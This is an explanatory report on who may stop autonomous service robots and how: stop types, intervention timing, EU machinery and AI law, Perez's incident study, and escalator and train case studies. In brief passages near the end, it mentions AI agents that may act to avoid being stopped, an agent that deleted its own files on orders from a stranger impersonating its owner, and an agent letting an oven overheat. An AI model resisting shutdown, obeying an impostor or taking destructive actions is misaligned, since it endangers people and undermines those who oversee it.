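# Stopping autonomous service robots: who may halt them and how people are made able to

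## Service robots, the people around them, and the kinds of stop

Service robots do useful work for people outside industrial production. They carry linen and medicines through hospitals, bring plates to restaurant tables, scrub the floors of shopping malls and deliver parcels along pavements. Most drive themselves, and most of the people they pass did not buy them and never trained to work beside them. Any of those people may need a robot to stop, and so may the companies and public bodies responsible for it.

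The formal definition of a service robot is broader than everyday usage. The international standards body, ISO (2021), defines a robot as a programmed, motor-driven mechanism with a degree of autonomy, which is the ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. A service robot is any such robot that performs useful tasks for humans or equipment, unless the robot is itself medical equipment. The term therefore covers a cart that brings supplies to the operating theatre but not a surgical robot.

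For stopping, it matters who crosses the robot's path. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, classifies transport robots on this basis in *World Robotics*. Where only trained people cross the path, the supplier can expect everyone nearby to know the dos and don'ts. Where visitors or shoppers cross it, the robot must cope with unsafe behaviour, for instance by slowing down or stopping. Hospitals fall into both categories because they have back corridors for trained staff as well as public areas, and one delivery can pass through both. Some robots are intended for use around trained people only. Omron's *Mobile Robot LD Safety Guide* (2019) restricts the vicinity of the robot to trained personnel and requires a risk analysis before anyone uses it in areas open to the public.

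### How a robot moves through a building

An installer first maps the building and marks the places the robot must not enter. The robot estimates its position by comparing this map with what its laser scanners and cameras detect. A planner, ordinary software on the robot's main computer, computes a route to the next destination and sends speeds to the wheel motors. When a trolley blocks the way, the planner searches for a path around it.

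A safety system runs separately from the route planner. The *MiR250 Shelf Carrier User Guide* (Mobile Industrial Robots, 2023) describes such a system on a warehouse carrier, though the company rules out medical use for this robot. A safety controller takes signals from the scanners, wheel sensors and emergency stop buttons, and it can cut power to the motors regardless of the planned route. The scanners monitor a protective field around the robot, which grows as the robot speeds up, and the robot stops if a person is inside it.

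This system is deliberately narrow and has gaps. Omron's robots apply their protective fields only above 0.3 metres per second (0.225 on some models); below that speed they rely on ordinary obstacle avoidance. If a robot is turning on the spot, an obstacle in its way does not trigger an emergency stop, so Omron tells personnel to keep clear. Protective fields also do not help when a robot drives smoothly into the wrong ward, leaks from its cabinet or blocks the way for a resuscitation team, so a person has to notice these problems.

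### Who may want it halted

ISO's vocabulary describes a single person "designated to start, monitor and stop the intended operation", which fits a machine with an operator standing at it. With a service robot, several parties share that job, so the users of ISO's *Robotics* (ISO 31101), a separate standard on managing the safety of robot services, include facility operators, service providers, system integrators and robot suppliers. The table shows what is typical of the seven roles that cover most cases, though any particular site will differ.

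| Who | What they typically see | What they can typically reach |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander: anyone near the robot who neither uses it nor works with it | The robot itself, for the few seconds it takes to pass | A button on the robot, if they recognise it and can get to it |
| Site staff: people who work where the robot runs, such as nurses, guards and waiters | The robot, its usual routes, and what is going on around it | The same button, perhaps a pause control on its screen, perhaps a phone number |
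| Supervisor: the person responsible for watching robots that run without a permanent operator | Alerts, positions and sometimes camera pictures, often for many robots at once | A remote pause or stop command, as long as the network holds |
| Fleet operator: the company or department that runs the robots and employs or contracts the supervisors | Logs and repeated faults across robots and sites | Every robot in the fleet, through software or through its staff |
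| Manufacturer | Fault reports from many customers | Software updates, safety notices, recalls |
| Site owner | Complaints and incidents on the premises | Doors, lifts and the contract |
| Public authority | Incident reports, complaints, its own inspections | Orders and permits, but no control on the robot |

The people closest to a service robot usually know the least about how it works. A visitor may have the best view of a robot pressing against a wheelchair but not know what it will do next. The manufacturer may know that a software version handles glass doors incorrectly, but has nobody in the corridor. The supervisor, a role that EU machinery law also defines, falls between the two in both knowledge and proximity, and relies on the information the robot transmits.

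Stop authority is the recognised right of a person or body to halt a robot, whether or not they have the means to do so. For example, a city inspector can have full authority over a pavement robot but no button to stop it. A patient within arm's reach of a stop button can have no idea whether they are allowed to press it.

### Five kinds of stop in one corridor

In this invented example, a hospital's supply robot, a waist-high cabinet on wheels, travels from the lift to a storeroom at the far end of a ward.

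A pause is an ordinary halt in which the robot keeps its task and can resume it. For example, a nurse who needs the corridor clear for a bed can tap the robot's screen to halt it, then tap again to send it on its way. Mobile Industrial Robots calls this an "operational stop". The moving parts of its robot stay connected to power during the stop.

A protective stop is one that the robot's own safety system triggers. If a child runs out of a side room, for example, the scanner detects the child and the safety controller stops the wheels without anyone pressing anything. The stop may also end without anyone's help. The MiR250 drives on once the scanner's field has been clear for two seconds. A protective stop caused by a fault lasts until somebody resolves the fault.

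Now a corner of the cabinet catches a patient's drip line and starts to drag the stand. The scanner is checking for obstacles in front of the robot, and there are none. A nurse hits the red button. An emergency stop starts with one deliberate human action, overrides the robot's other functions, and needs a deliberate reset. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the governing standard, usually cited as ISO 13850, requires that the function be available at all times and that the decision to press "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". The second requirement matters a great deal to people who know nothing about robots, because it means the designer should already have worked out whether stopping will make things worse, so the nurse doesn't have to.

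This button is often needed in situations a scanner cannot recognise. For its cleaning robot, SoftBank Robotics' *How do I stop the Machine in an emergency?* lists smoke, strange smells, damage to property and an evacuation of the building. ISO also requires that the emergency stop complement other protective measures, not replace them. The button should not be used for routine pauses either. Mobile Industrial Robots warns that its buttons can fail after too many presses, and directs users to the robot's interface for everyday stops.

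The nurse frees the line. The patient is fine, but the charge nurse does not want the robot back on the ward until someone has looked at the cabinet, so two porters push it into the storeroom and hang a sign on it. Withdrawal means taking one robot out of service and out of the way until someone with the authority to do so clears its return. It stays in force through a flat battery or a change of shift, whereas an emergency stop lasts only until a reset, which may be thirty seconds later.

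That evening the hospital learns of similar snags on two other wards and suspends all twelve of its robots. A suspension covers a whole fleet or service, and the fleet operator, the site owner or a public authority can order it. Someone still has to carry out the order, preferably by parking the robots rather than freezing each one where it is.

Manufacturers do not use these names consistently. The MiR250, for example, has a "manual stop" button that puts the robot into the same state as a protective stop, even though a person presses it. When a label is unclear, it is more useful to know what can trigger the stop and what has to happen before the robot moves again.

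### What happens to the power

Engineers also number stops by how the machine removes its energy. The numbers come from IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, and Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* gives them in brief:

- Category 0 removes power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a halt under control and then removes power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a halt under control and leaves the power on.

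A category 0 stop can be slower than the others because it cuts power to the motors, which then can't brake. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* explains that the drive coasts to a standstill over a time that depends on the physics of the load. Mobile robots avoid this with mechanical brakes that are held open by electricity and closed by springs when the power goes. In category 1, the motors brake before the power is cut, which allows a gentler deceleration, an advantage for a tall cabinet that might tip. In category 2, the motors stay powered and can hold the robot in position, which suits a pause but is poorly suited to an emergency, since a fault in a live drive could still produce movement.

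A stop's category is separate from its kind, so you cannot tell from the number alone who started the stop or how urgent it was. ISO allows category 0 or 1 for an emergency stop, depending on the risk assessment, and manufacturers choose differently. Pressing the red button triggers a category 0 stop on the MiR250 and a category 1 stop on Omron's robots. The MiR250 makes a category 1 stop when a person is in its protective field.

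### Releasing the button is not starting the robot

After someone presses an emergency stop button, the stop must hold until a person resets it by hand, and, in ISO's words, "the reset shall not initiate machine start up". Releasing the button only makes a restart possible, and starting the machine takes a separate action.

The drip line example shows why the two-step rule matters. By the time a porter finds the robot stopped in the corridor with its button down, the nurse who pressed it may have left with the patient, and the porter does not know what happened. If twisting the button free restarted the wheels, the robot would pull on the tangled line again before he knew about it. The two-step rule gives him a moment to look. ISO also calls for the instructions to require an inspection of the machine before any reset.

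The rule does not specify what the robot does after the second action. Omron's robot stays still until someone re-enables the motors, then waits two seconds and resumes its previous motion if it has room. The University of Hertfordshire's *Releasing the emergency stop* warns users of a research robot that the old destination may still be set and that the robot may head for it immediately. After a protective stop triggered by an obstacle, the robot may set off again without any human action. A bystander who has just seen a robot stop cannot easily tell which of these cases applies.

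### Intervention time

The right to stop a robot is useful only to the extent that the person who holds it can notice a problem, reach a control and act in time. An assessment of any arrangement for stopping robots should check whether people can do this, even if the written rules assign authority clearly.

Intervention time puts a measure on it. It runs from the start of a problem to the moment the robot is in a safe state, and it has four parts:

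T = t(notice) + t(decide) + t(reach) + t(stop)

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), the first edition of the emergency stop standard, contains a timeline that runs from when a person becomes aware that a stop is necessary, through pressing the button, to reset and restart. Beginning at awareness is reasonable for a machine with an operator beside it, but when nobody is watching a robot, the time before someone becomes aware may be the longest part.

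In the earlier drip line example, with invented figures, the robot travels at 0.8 metres per second. The nurse notices the dragging stand after 3 seconds and takes 1 second to decide to stop the robot, which is then 4 metres ahead of her. Walking at 1.8 metres per second, she gains 1 metre every second and reaches the button after 4 seconds. The robot then takes 1 second and 0.4 metres to stop. Over the full 9 seconds, it drags the stand 6.8 metres. Brakes twice as strong would save half a second, while a stop control in her pocket would save most of the 4 seconds she spends walking.

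The time a person needs to reach the button on a robot that is driving away is the gap between them divided by the difference in their speeds, so it rises steeply as the robot gets faster. The MiR250's safety system permits up to 1.3 metres per second with a shelf on board, and at that speed the nurse takes 8 seconds to close the same 4-metre gap. Without a shelf the limit is 2.07 metres per second, at which she cannot reach the button at a walk, even if it meets every rule for colour and wiring.

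For a remote supervisor, the delay is divided differently. Reaching the control may take a second, because it is on the screen. Noticing may take 15 seconds if the robot has no sensor for a snagged line and raises an alert only when its wheels begin to strain. Deciding may take another 5 while the supervisor opens a camera view and tries to see what is happening. With the same braking, the robot stops after 22 seconds and about 17 metres (figures again invented), so in this case the supervisor is much less able to help the patient than the nurse is, despite having more authority.

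Some hazards arise too quickly for a person to stop the robot. A child stepping out one metre ahead of it leaves about a second to react, so the protective stop has to work without human action. Human intervention is for problems that develop over several seconds or minutes, or that the robot's sensors cannot recognise.

Timing ends when the robot reaches a safe state, meaning that it has stopped and endangers nobody. A robot that stops across a fire door, or with its weight on the drip line, is still a hazard. Someone then has to move it, but releasing the brakes on both the MiR250 and Omron's robots takes battery power. Omron reserves the job for qualified people who have read the manual, and there may be none on a ward at night.

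## What laws and standards require

In the European Union, the duty to make a robot stoppable falls mainly on its manufacturer. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets the safety requirements that a machine must meet before anyone may sell it or put it into service there. Its Annex III includes rules for supervising a self-driving machine remotely. The AI Act also requires human oversight of certain AI systems, but an amendment in July 2026 changed how it applies to machinery. Voluntary standards supply much of the engineering detail.

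### Which robots the Machinery Regulation covers

The regulation defines machinery as linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system and a specific application. This definition clearly covers service robots. The regulation excludes, among other things, household appliances for domestic use and machines specially built for temporary research use in laboratories or for the police or the military. It therefore covers a mall's security robot but not one designed for a police force.

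The regulation only partly covers delivery robots on pavements. Under its preamble, it applies to road vehicles for which no more specific EU law exists, except for the risks of driving on public roads. National law must cover those risks, and it is unclear from the preamble whether a pavement counts as a public road.

Under the preamble, manufacturers should also allow for consumers' inexperience, including when a machine normally provides a service to them. This helps a restaurant guest who has to work out which button stops the robot at the table. The passage does not mention passers-by who are not customers.

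The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI regulations*, an article from the machinery-compliance firm IBF Solutions, describes a joint request by industry groups to delay the provisions on those two subjects. As of April, the European Commission foresaw no delay to the cybersecurity provisions, according to the draft minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). In July, AREA (2026), a European trade association, still listed 20 January 2027 in its tracker of EU legislation, and the amendment adopted that month did not change the date.

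Machinery placed on the EU market before that date must instead comply with the 2006 Machinery Directive (Baker McKenzie, 2025), which has no rules on remote supervisors. Two robots of the same model could therefore operate in the same corridor in 2028 under different rules, so an auditor needs to know when the manufacturer supplied each one.

### What a supervisor can see and order

Point 3.1.1 of Annex III defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which all its essential safety functions work without the permanent interaction of an operator. The supervisor is the person responsible for supervising the machinery. The supervisory function is a device for "remote non permanent surveillance" through which the supervisor receives information or alerts and gives limited orders.

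Under point 3.2.4, the supervisor may order the robot to stop, start, or move to a safe position and a safe state. The listed orders do not include steering it around a trolley so that it can finish a delivery.

The function must accept these orders only when the supervisor can see the robot's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the robot's protective devices are operational. A camera picture should count as indirect sight, but a dot moving across a floor plan probably should not, because it shows the robot's movement without showing what is around it.

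These conditions make sense for starting and moving the robot, because a supervisor who restarted it blind could drag the drip stand again. Point 3.3 also requires the robot's control system to perform its safety functions by itself even when carrying out a remote order, so a supervisor can't use the start command to drive the robot into someone standing in its protective field.

The information must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the robot's operation, movement and safe positioning. It must also alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require intervention. A robot with no sensor for a snagged line, like the one in the drip line example, would have difficulty meeting this requirement. The regulation sets no maximum delay for an alert and no time within which the supervisor must respond, so a manufacturer could comply with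 the wording even if intervention came far too late to help.

Finally, the robot must not be able to operate while the supervisory function is inactive. This is consistent with the definition, which says that surveillance is not permanent, if the device must always be active but a person need not always be watching it. On that reading, a console could be left on all night in an empty room, with nobody there to read the alerts. That would defeat the purpose of the alerts, but point 3.2.4 contains no staffing rule that excludes it.

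### If the camera fails while the robot is moving

The sight condition applies to all three orders, including the order to stop. Read literally, it requires the supervisory function to reject a stop command when the camera fails. The condition on protective devices is even stranger, because a supervisor who learns that the scanner has failed would be unable to stop the robot because of that failure.

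ISO's standard requires an emergency stop to be available at all times, so a remote stop that works only with a good picture does not comply. The literal reading still has some merit, because a supervisor without a picture can't tell whether stopping the robot would cause harm, for instance by leaving it in a lift doorway.

The last rule of point 3.2.4 offers a better solution. If the supervisor has lost the view, the function no longer gives the complete and accurate picture that the regulation requires, so it is reasonable to treat it as inactive. The robot must then stop on its own, without a command. As an invented example, suppose a robot is travelling at 0.8 metres per second. If it starts braking 2 seconds after the last good picture, it covers 1.6 metres before braking and another 0.4 while braking. If it carried on and did not accept remote stops during a one-minute camera failure,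 it would cover 48 metres.

A manufacturer who takes this route has to accept more stops, because the robot halts whenever it loses its network connection. It also halts wherever it is, perhaps across a fire door, and a supervisor without a picture is not allowed to order it to a safer place. The regulation accepts indirect sight, so fixed corridor cameras might provide a second view where the site owner agrees to share them. Otherwise somebody on site has to go and look.

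The manufacturer could also add a separate remote emergency stop that does not pass through the supervisory function. The sight condition applies only to that function, so the wording seems to allow this. The manufacturer would still be wise to record its reasoning in the technical file, because a court could take a narrower view of what the wording allows.

### What "where relevant" leaves open

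These requirements apply only "where relevant". The regulation does not specify when a supervisory function is relevant, and its preamble leaves the manufacturer to determine, through a risk assessment, which requirements apply to a product. The maker of a restaurant robot could argue that a remote supervisor would add nothing because a waiter is always within a few metres. If that argument holds, the robot does not need a supervisory function, and the duty to alert and the rule against running unsupervised do not apply either.

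That result may be fair in a small dining room, but it is much harder to defend for a hospital robot that uses service corridors at night, where the nearest person may be behind two doors. Because the phrase lets the manufacturer decide before it knows the building, a buyer should ask for the part of the risk assessment that covers supervision and check its assumptions against the site.

The Commission's official guide to the regulation is the natural place to clear this up, but its notes on autonomous mobile machines have been slow to appear. In April 2026 the European Commission's *Machinery Regulation Editorial Group status report* (2026) still listed these machines as a topic to take up after overhead power lines. By 11 November, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission had released four chapters, on cybersecurity, seating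 and restraints, vibration, and power lines, but the editors were still finalising the notes on autonomous mobile machines.

Even the finished guide will not settle how the sight condition should be read. The European Commission told its expert group that the guide is purely supportive and non-binding. At the same meeting, member states discussing an ambiguous rule on seat belts warned that the guide could offer an interpretation but that courts would follow the legal text.

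### Remote drivers and stop buttons

People steer some robots remotely, for example when a delivery robot gets stuck at a kerb. Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone responsible for a machine's movement is a driver, even if they guide it by remote control. A staff member who supervises twenty robots and takes over the steering of one arguably becomes its driver.

The change of role brings in different rules. Under point 3.3.3, a remote-controlled machine must stop automatically and immediately in four situations: when the driver loses control, when it receives a stop signal, when it detects a fault in a safety-related part, and when no validation signal arrives within a specified time. The last situation requires a timer, called a watchdog, and the manufacturer has to choose its length because the regulation does not give one. A stop signal to a remote-controlled machine does not depend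 on a working camera, which is another reason to doubt that the drafters meant to block a supervisor's stop.

Point 3.3.3 requires an autonomous machine either to work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, or to carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. It requires both protections if the risk assessment shows that both are needed. Service robots depend on detection because a ward or a shopping mall cannot be fenced off.

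Point 3.3.3 also exempts the travelling function from the annex's general rules on stopping (section 1.2.4), including the rule on emergency stops. Instead, the driver must have a main device for slowing down and stopping, plus an independent emergency device where safety requires one. A robot in autonomous mode has no driver, so none of the four points discussed here clearly requires a button that lets a nurse or bystander stop the wheels. The case for such a button has to come from the manufacturer's risk assessment or from a standard, and a buyer who wants buttons within reach on every side should write them into the purchase contract.

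Article 5 lets member states add rules to protect people while a machine is installed or in use, as long as those rules do not require changes to the machine that are incompatible with the regulation. A country could probably require a hospital to have a trained person on every shift, but it would have a weaker legal case for requiring an extra button on a robot that already complies.

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendment

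The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets three duties for "high-risk" AI systems that bear directly on stopping. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*). Under Article 14(4)(e), overseers must be able to interrupt the system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", and it must come to a halt in a safe state (text from DATUREX, a German data-protection firm).

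The other two duties fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. Article 26(2), quoted in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 26(5) requires it to suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and to inform the provider and the authorities. Together, the three duties would require a robot to have a stop control, a capable person to oversee it and the hospital to act on what that person finds.

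Most service robots will probably not count as high-risk, because a robot has to meet two tests. First, its AI must be either a safety component or itself a product that EU product law covers. Second, the product must need an assessment by an outside body. For machinery, the second test depends on a list in the Machinery Regulation, which includes machines whose safety functions rely on self-evolving machine learning.

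A robot that uses AI to choose its route but protects people with a conventional scanner and safety controller is likely to fall outside, while one that relies on a learning system to recognise people and trigger the protective stop could be covered. It is debatable whether a trained model that no longer changes counts as self-evolving. The Commission's April status report described a "wide variety of positions" among the experts drafting the guide's part on AI safety functions, and that draft had still not been fully approved by October, according to IBF Solutions.

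The July amendment, the Digital Omnibus, clarified part of the boundary of the high-risk category. Under the official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI that serves only convenience, service efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Needing an outside assessment only because of radio interference does not make a product high-risk either, so a robot will not fall into the category because it has a Wi-Fi module.

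The exception for dangerous failures could matter for route planners. In the drip line example, the planner makes a mistake that the scanner would miss, although a manufacturer will say that a planner's mistakes are harmless because the safety system catches them.

The Omnibus made a larger change by moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of Annex I, the AI Act's list of EU product laws. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A, but only a few of its provisions apply to those under Section B, and Articles 14 and 26 are not among them. Since 27 July 2026, a hospital therefore can't rely on either article for the safety AI in an ordinary supply robot, even one that meets both tests for high risk.

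The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028, the same date to which the Omnibus postponed the AI Act's own rules for high-risk AI in products. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a commentary that reproduces the amendments, concludes that the protection has been moved, not dropped. This seems right for the manufacturer's duties, because the new requirements must reflect the AI Act's design rules, including the stop function in Article 14, as well as its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

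That list omits Article 26. Unless the Commission goes further than the amendment requires, the maker of a high-risk robot will have to provide a stop function, but neither law will oblige the hospital to suspend the robots when they become dangerous or to appoint someone competent to use that function. The Machinery Regulation is poorly suited to such duties anyway, because it regulates the companies that make and supply machines. National law on safety at work may provide some of the missing protection for nurses and porters, but it is less certain to help visitors.

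Opinion on the move is divided. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from Eurogip, a French body concerned with occupational risks, describes a practical gain for manufacturers, who in principle no longer need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that AI now performs safety-critical functions in machines, and that workers can die when it fails. Robot design should suffer little if the Commission delivers the new requirements on time. The objection is stronger for how organisations use robots, because the amendment puts nothing in place of Article 26.

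A mall patrol robot that identifies people remotely by their faces may still fall under the AI Act's full rules. Remote biometric identification is on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, which the move to Section B does not affect. If the law permits this use at all, Articles 14 and 26 will apply to the recognition system from 2 December 2027. A control that switches off face recognition but leaves the robot driving could therefore satisfy them.

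The Omnibus also added Article 60a, under which member states may allow companies to test high-risk AI in machinery under real-world conditions, following a plan agreed with the competent authority. The authority can ask for the plan to include a named person with a working stop control at every trial.

### Standards for service robots

Standards are voluntary, but manufacturers have a strong reason to follow those the Commission cites under the Machinery Regulation, because a machine built to a cited standard is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. In April 2026 the Commission and the European standards bodies were close to finishing a review of about 670 standards written under the old directive. They planned to attach restrictions to standards that fall short of new requirements, such as those on AI. Following an older standard therefore may not prove that a robot's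 supervisory function complies with the regulation.

The main safety standard for robots that work close to people outside industry is ISO 13482, published in 2014 for what it calls personal care robots. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robots, excludes service and healthcare robots, so certification to it is little help to a hospital buying a robotic delivery cart.

*On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* (Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard, 2021) argues that ISO 13482 assumes private spaces and neglects bystanders. This is a serious gap when someone needs to stop a robot, because a manufacturer can expect the person nearest the robot in a private home to have had some introduction to it, whereas a passer-by in a mall has had none and may be a child.

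A revision of ISO 13482 had reached its final draft by mid-2026. Buyers can judge whether it addresses the criticism by looking for requirements that treat bystanders as people who may need to stop the robot, not only as obstacles to detect.

ISO 31101 is also meant for organisations that run robots, so it comes closest in this group to the deployer duties that the Omnibus did not carry over. Because it is voluntary, a site owner who wants to hold a fleet operator to it has to put it in the contract.

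## Deciding who may stop a robot

EU law mostly regulates what a robot must be able to do and leaves the organisation running the robot to decide who may halt it. If a hospital never decides, its staff will decide for themselves, probably differently on each shift.

Oren Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, divides the decision into four questions:

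- What can people stop, and at what risk? (technical affordances)
- Who may stop it? (interruption authority)
- What evidence justifies a stop? (epistemic triggers)
- Whose knowledge counts, an expert's or anyone's? (epistemic standing)

Who may stop a machine differs between technologies. Anyone may stop an escalator, because the danger is visible and stopping is generally safe. An abrupt halt at a chemical plant can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order. On a railway, passengers can raise an alarm, but halting one train affects those behind it, so drivers and controllers have to coordinate the response. Perez considers AI agents the hardest case, because several companies each control only part of the system and the system may act to avoid being stopped.

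A supply robot in a corridor is most like the escalator. In the drip line example, the nurse could see the stand dragging and did not need to know about robotics to judge that the robot should stop. The comparison is weaker when the robot is carrying urgent blood or standing in a lift doorway, because stopping then has its own dangers. Twelve robots sharing two lifts are also somewhat like a railway, because one stopped robot can hold up the rest.

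### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez looked for evidence in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded 1,400 incidents using fixed instructions. Perez excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213. In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, an institution usually stopped it, such as a company withdrawing its product, a regulator or a court. Technical cut-offs inside the system stopped it in only 32 cases.

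In 340 of the unstopped incidents, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but some part of it was missing. For most kinds of harm, the missing part was usually legal authority. For physical harm, the missing part was technical in 51 incidents and legal in 13.

The figures for physical harm do not show that robots lack stop buttons. Only nine of the 51 incidents involved robots, while 18 involved chatbots, mostly through self-harm or medical advice. The technical label also covers hazard detection that nobody had built yet. One of Perez's examples is a security robot that hit a small child in a Silicon Valley mall in 2016 and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez does not count withdrawing a robot after the harm is over as a stop.

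The coding is also uncertain. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of the retained incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the models agreed, chosen from the harder cases, and changed the coding of five. He describes the breakdown by type of harm as exploratory, and there is no measure of how well the models agreed on whether a gap was legal or technical.

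A more serious problem for anyone planning how to stop robots is that the database may miss problems that people stopped in time. If a nurse presses the red button before a drip line pulls out, there may be no incident to report. The 80% figure therefore applies only to reported incidents, and people may well stop a much larger share of everyday robot problems.

Perez also surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and three of these, from the EU, Korea and Vietnam, cover stopping a system while it is running. He excluded laws on existing activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes, and the Machinery Regulation is not among the forty. The survey is therefore better evidence about AI law than about the law on robots. Still, none of the forty fully specifies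 how to coordinate a stop or when operation may resume, so a hospital will have to write much of that procedure itself.

### Should anyone be allowed to press the button?

The argument for letting anyone press the stop button is mainly that it saves time, because the person nearest the robot usually sees the danger first. Even attentive staff lose time if they have to come from elsewhere. *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026), by WMSC, the body that oversees rail safety in Washington, describes a rider who fell backwards on an escalator. The station manager stopped the escalator about 57 seconds later. In that time, a robot that had caught a drip stand while moving at 0.8 metres per second would drag it about 46 metres.

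Railways long ago gave many of their staff the power to stop a train. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which Perez consulted, drivers, guards and gatekeepers all had to carry detonators on duty, small charges that they clipped to the rail to warn the driver of an approaching train to stop. Staff likely to be near an obstruction could therefore stop a train, as could the signalman in his box.

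There are also good reasons for caution, most obviously pranks. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. A British train operator counted 219 malicious alarm activations in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each.

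Pressing a stop button needlessly usually does less harm on a robot than on a machine that carries passengers, who can be thrown off balance. If visitors to a hospital pressed the button needlessly fifty times a year, and each press took ten minutes of a porter's time (invented figures), porters would lose a little over eight hours a year. That seems a reasonable trade for a button that anyone can use.

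A stop in a bad place can do far more harm, for instance if the robot blocks a resuscitation team. On a modern train, an alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver, and the train keeps moving while the driver decides where to stop. This works because there is a driver to respond and because a tunnel is a poor place to evacuate passengers. A ward robot has no driver, and it could keep dragging a patient's line until someone responded. The button should therefore stop the robot directly, and the designer should reduce the harm of stopping in a bad place.

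The last objection is that nobody can tell who pressed the stop button. Perez notes that when everyone present can stop an escalator, it may be impossible to trace responsibility. A robot can log the time and place of each press, which is often enough to reveal a pattern of misuse. Identifying the person would require cameras or a login, and either could discourage someone with a good reason to press. Perez imagines an AI agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person present is a child without an account. A stop control that requires a staff code would likewise prevent a hospital visitor from stopping a robot.

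On balance, anyone should be able to use the emergency stop on the robot itself, since a visitor who presses it stops one robot in plain view. Remote controls should check who is giving the order, because a forged network command might halt all twelve robots. Perez describes a software agent that shut itself down and deleted its files because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

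### The escalator at Davis station

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and two pulled at him briefly before moving on, but nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. More than 22 minutes passed before staff of the MBTA, Boston's transit authority, made contact with him, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026). He died ten days later.

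The MBTA then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the emergency buttons. In July, a woman's clothing caught in the same escalator, and someone stopped it within about two minutes. She injured her hand. Elevator World's *MBTA escalators incident resulting in man's death sees second mishap* (2026) quotes an MBTA spokesperson advising that "any member of the public can stop an escalator" with the red button.

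The campaign may have helped, but these two cases can't prove it because they differed in other ways. The person who pressed the button in July was riding just ahead of the woman, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). Riders in February were passing on the staircase alongside, where it is easier to walk on and assume that someone else will help.

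People also pressed these buttons before the campaign. NBC10 Boston describes a bystander hitting the emergency stop when an escalator failed at an MBTA station in 2011. If bystanders already pressed the button in eight out of ten such emergencies (an invented figure), someone would probably have pressed it in July even without the campaign.

Publicity about the death is another possible explanation. Footage of the February accident drew wide coverage in May. City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) reports that in June, passers-by stopped an escalator that had trapped someone by their clothing, and the person escaped injury. The passers-by might have seen the campaign or the news, or they might have pressed the stop button anyway. Telling these explanations apart would take many more cases, preferably with a comparison between stations with and without the posters.

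A hospital could still copy the idea, since a sign saying that visitors may stop the robot costs almost nothing. To check whether the sign works, staff could ask visitors which button stops the robot and whether they think they may press it.

### Telling people that someone has received the alarm

On 25 August 2013, a London Underground train had moved about five metres out of Holland Park station when a passenger's emergency alarm brought it to a halt. Smoke and a burning smell, mainly from a faulty motor, had entered the train. The official investigation, RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014), reconstructs what happened next. (RAIB is Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch.)

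The driver opened an intercom to one carriage, where passengers reportedly shouted that there was a fire, but he thought he heard "fight". About 47 seconds after the train stopped, he called the control room, then left his cab to investigate without taking his radio. Controllers watching the platform on camera tried repeatedly to reach him.

Passengers set off seven alarms over almost three minutes. When the driver acknowledged an alarm, the words "driver aware" appeared only beneath the handle someone had pulled. He had trained for one alarm at a time and mistook the later ones for the first alarm sounding again. He also believed he had spoken to the whole train, but most passengers had heard nothing from him.

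The first person climbed out between two carriages about 100 seconds after the train stopped. Around 13 people, including children, got out this way before the driver opened the doors, just under four minutes after the stop. Perez writes that they climbed onto the track, but RAIB, drawing on station cameras, reports that they reached the platform.

The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) found that fear spread partly because passengers "perceived little or no response" to their alarms. The passengers were at almost no risk from fire, but they risked falling onto the track when they climbed between the carriages. The stop had worked, and a prompt announcement might have prevented most of the danger that followed.

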